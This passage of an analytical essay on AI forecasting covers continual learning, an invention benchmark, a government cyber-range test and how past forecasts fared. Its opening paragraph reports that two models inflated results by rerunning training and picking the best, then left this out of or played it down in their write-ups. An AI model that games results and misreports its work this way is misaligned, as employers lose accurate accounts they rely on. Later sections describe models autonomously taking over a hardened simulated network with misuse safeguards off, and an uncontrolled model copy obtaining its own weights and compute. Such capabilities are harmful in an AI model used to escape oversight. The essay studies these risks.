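Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best. If runs differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will average about 1.5 points above the true level. The models' reasoning shows that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out entirely. An agent that works alone for months has to rely on its own records, so this habit could harm its later work as well as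 mislead its employer.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished, and they had probably trained on the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried the method but abandoned it after several experiments with discouraging results. When Owen and Bye put the paper's full text into Fable 5's context, the model still fell short of the published result. So the method was hard to implement as well as to think of, which is consistent with how often models misapply supplied material on CL-bench.

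The comparison with people is harsher on the models than it looks, because Owen and Bye chose a method that had succeeded, and nobody counted the human projects that used 3,000 processor-hours and found nothing. Most research teams would presumably also fail to match one of the year's better ideas on demand. The sample is also small, with one invention and two models. The result is good evidence that these models couldn't reliably do such research alone, but it tells us little about how far they were from an ordinary researcher.

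### An unfamiliar network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a very different result on December 1. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models took control of the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The network had strong security controls, and its designers had not deliberately left a way in.

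Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |

The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks. They kept adapting, with fixed weights, for most of a day or longer. This surprised the people who had spent five months building the network and expected it to withstand them for much longer.

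*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against misuse. The network had automatic protection but no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack, and one standard protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no real users, and the goal was narrow. A configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, AISI thinks a larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve the results.

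GPT-6.2 Astra beat this network in all twelve runs, so we can be 95% confident that it would succeed against this network at least 78% of the time. The runs don't measure how often it would beat a different network, or one whose defenses someone changed halfway through.

Some of the contrast between hacking and invention in these two tests must come from the difference between model generations. The models that beat the network are newer than the ones that were given the clean version of the invention test, and Astra's attempt at inventing doesn't count because it already had the answer. Sol failed both tests. These results therefore don't establish that models in general are good at hacking and bad at invention.

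Differences in feedback probably explain much of the rest. An experiment on a network takes seconds or minutes, costs almost nothing, and usually has a clear result. In research on training methods, each experiment uses hours of processor time, and a small improvement is hard to tell from chance. An agent equally good at forming and testing hypotheses in both settings would learn far more per dollar from experiments on the network.

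### How earlier forecasts did

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
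|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
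| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests in the table, but still forecast far too low. One reason Todd gives is that small early gains are easy to dismiss. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%.

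Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for longer forecasts, something expected within two years would take two to six, which overlaps with Patel's estimate of five to ten years for human-level continual learning. That is a big extrapolation from short forecasts, but it suggests the two camps may be closer than they sound. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers thought extreme, was one of the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it predicted.

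The mathematics result counts against one sceptical argument. Todd had thought that producing new insights might be much harder for AI than solving hard problems with known answers, and gave it only a 7% chance of solving such an open problem by December 2027. If it was much harder, models overcame the difficulty quickly, at least where a proof is either right or wrong.

None of the questions in the table concerns learning on the job or working alone for months, so the scoring can't settle the dispute between Patel and Amodei. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. This is roughly what Patel would expect if models were very good at defined problems but still poor employees, though it could also be because companies take a while to reorganize.

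### Fixed weights and frequent releases

Small models trained on linear functions can't learn quadratics from examples, however long the prompt. These experiments hold the weights fixed, so they don't show that AI progress must be slow, even if deployed systems are limited to what they learned in training. When current models fail at a whole type of problem, developers can add it to the training of the next ones.

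A company's agent that learned nothing on the job would still improve a great deal if the company switched to each new model, because new models arrive quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete had been doubling every four months in METR's original measurements, an eightfold increase in a year. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the AI can run unattended.

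AI may be shortening the cycle further. METR studied Anthropic with access to internal data and concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from going further. Mowshowitz adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

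Retraining can't fully replace learning during use. It comes too late for an agent whose database changed this morning. It also depends on the developer, which matters a good deal for the threat METR described in 2023, because a system running outside anyone's control would get no new release. It would have to adapt through context and notes, or obtain its own weights and the computing power to train them. Forecasters can therefore infer little from the limits of in-context learning about how capable next year's models will be, but rather more about how long an uncontrolled copy of this year's model could cope.

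### From test scores to working alone

The opposite mistake is to infer open-ended autonomy from a benchmark score, because a test lasts hours and the work may last months. Suppose an agent gets through a day's work without a serious mistake 97% of the time, and any serious mistake left uncorrected ruins the project. The agent's chance of lasting 90 days is 0.97^90, or about 6%. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the daily risk falls from 3% to 0.3% and its chance of lasting 90 days rises to 76%. Over long periods, noticing mistakes can therefore matter more than avoiding them, and it is one of the things models do least reliably in unfamiliar conditions.

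Much open-ended work also gives feedback too slowly or too rarely to learn from. Patel points out that models have improved slowly at using ordinary computer programs, even though checking whether an order went through is easy. Coding agents can practice on a thousand identical copies of a project at once, but a shopping website will block a thousand agents that try the same checkout. Companies can build copies of websites, but it is much harder to copy a lawsuit or an election, where the result may take a year and nobody can rerun the events with one decision changed.

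METR's latest tests, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), include work that depends on judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI found something similar when it tried six models on its own staff's work. None of the six, which included the two models that lead Epoch's index of general capability, met the standard it expects of an employee.

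This kind of standard can hide progress, since a model that does nine tenths of a job well still fails. It is still the right standard for autonomous work, because nobody else is there to finish the job.

### What would change a forecast

The most useful experiment would measure the gains from learning on the job separately from those due to better weights. A company could take an agent that has worked for six months and test its old model and the newest one on the same new jobs, each with and without the agent's notes and history. If this experience raised the old model's completion rate from 40% to 50% and the new model's from 60% to 80%, the gain would be 10 points for the old model and 20 for the new one, which would suggest that retraining makes models better at using experience. Nobody has published such a comparison over months. Continual Learning Bench compares agents with and without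 experience, but only over tens of problems and not yet for the newest models.

How long an agent keeps improving matters as much as how well it performs. If an agent with fixed weights is still improving in its sixth month, Patel's main argument fails. If it levels off after a week, longer contexts alone are unlikely to be enough, and forecasters would need to predict when companies can safely update weights during use. Ou reports that the newest models gain almost as much from ten playthroughs of a board game as people do. This supports Amodei's view, but ten games are closer to a week of experience than to six months.

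For ARC-AGI-4, existing models' first-day scores will be more informative than scores a year later, because a model released before the test can't have been trained for it. A high first-day score would be strong evidence against Chollet's view. A low score followed by a quick rise would repeat the pattern of ARC-AGI-3 and mean that developers still have to catch up with each new kind of problem.

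Epoch AI plans to expand its invention test and run it again. The test would be more useful to forecasters if it included several inventions newer than any model's training data, and human teams working under the same limit of 3,000 processor-hours. The UK network test would be more useful with more networks and with defenders who respond. A model that kept its access while people changed the defenses would show something much closer to autonomous adaptation than one that solved a fixed puzzle, however hard.

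Forecasters can also count real-world discoveries, where nobody chose the problems to suit a test. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) reported that discovery had sped up sharply for software vulnerabilities and somewhat for mathematical results, but had not changed dramatically for optimizations. That order roughly matches how easily an agent can check its own work in each field. METR counted only public discoveries, so companies may know of more. If discovery sped up similarly in a field with slow and noisy feedback, such as materials design, forecasters would have reason to shorten their timelines for other fields.
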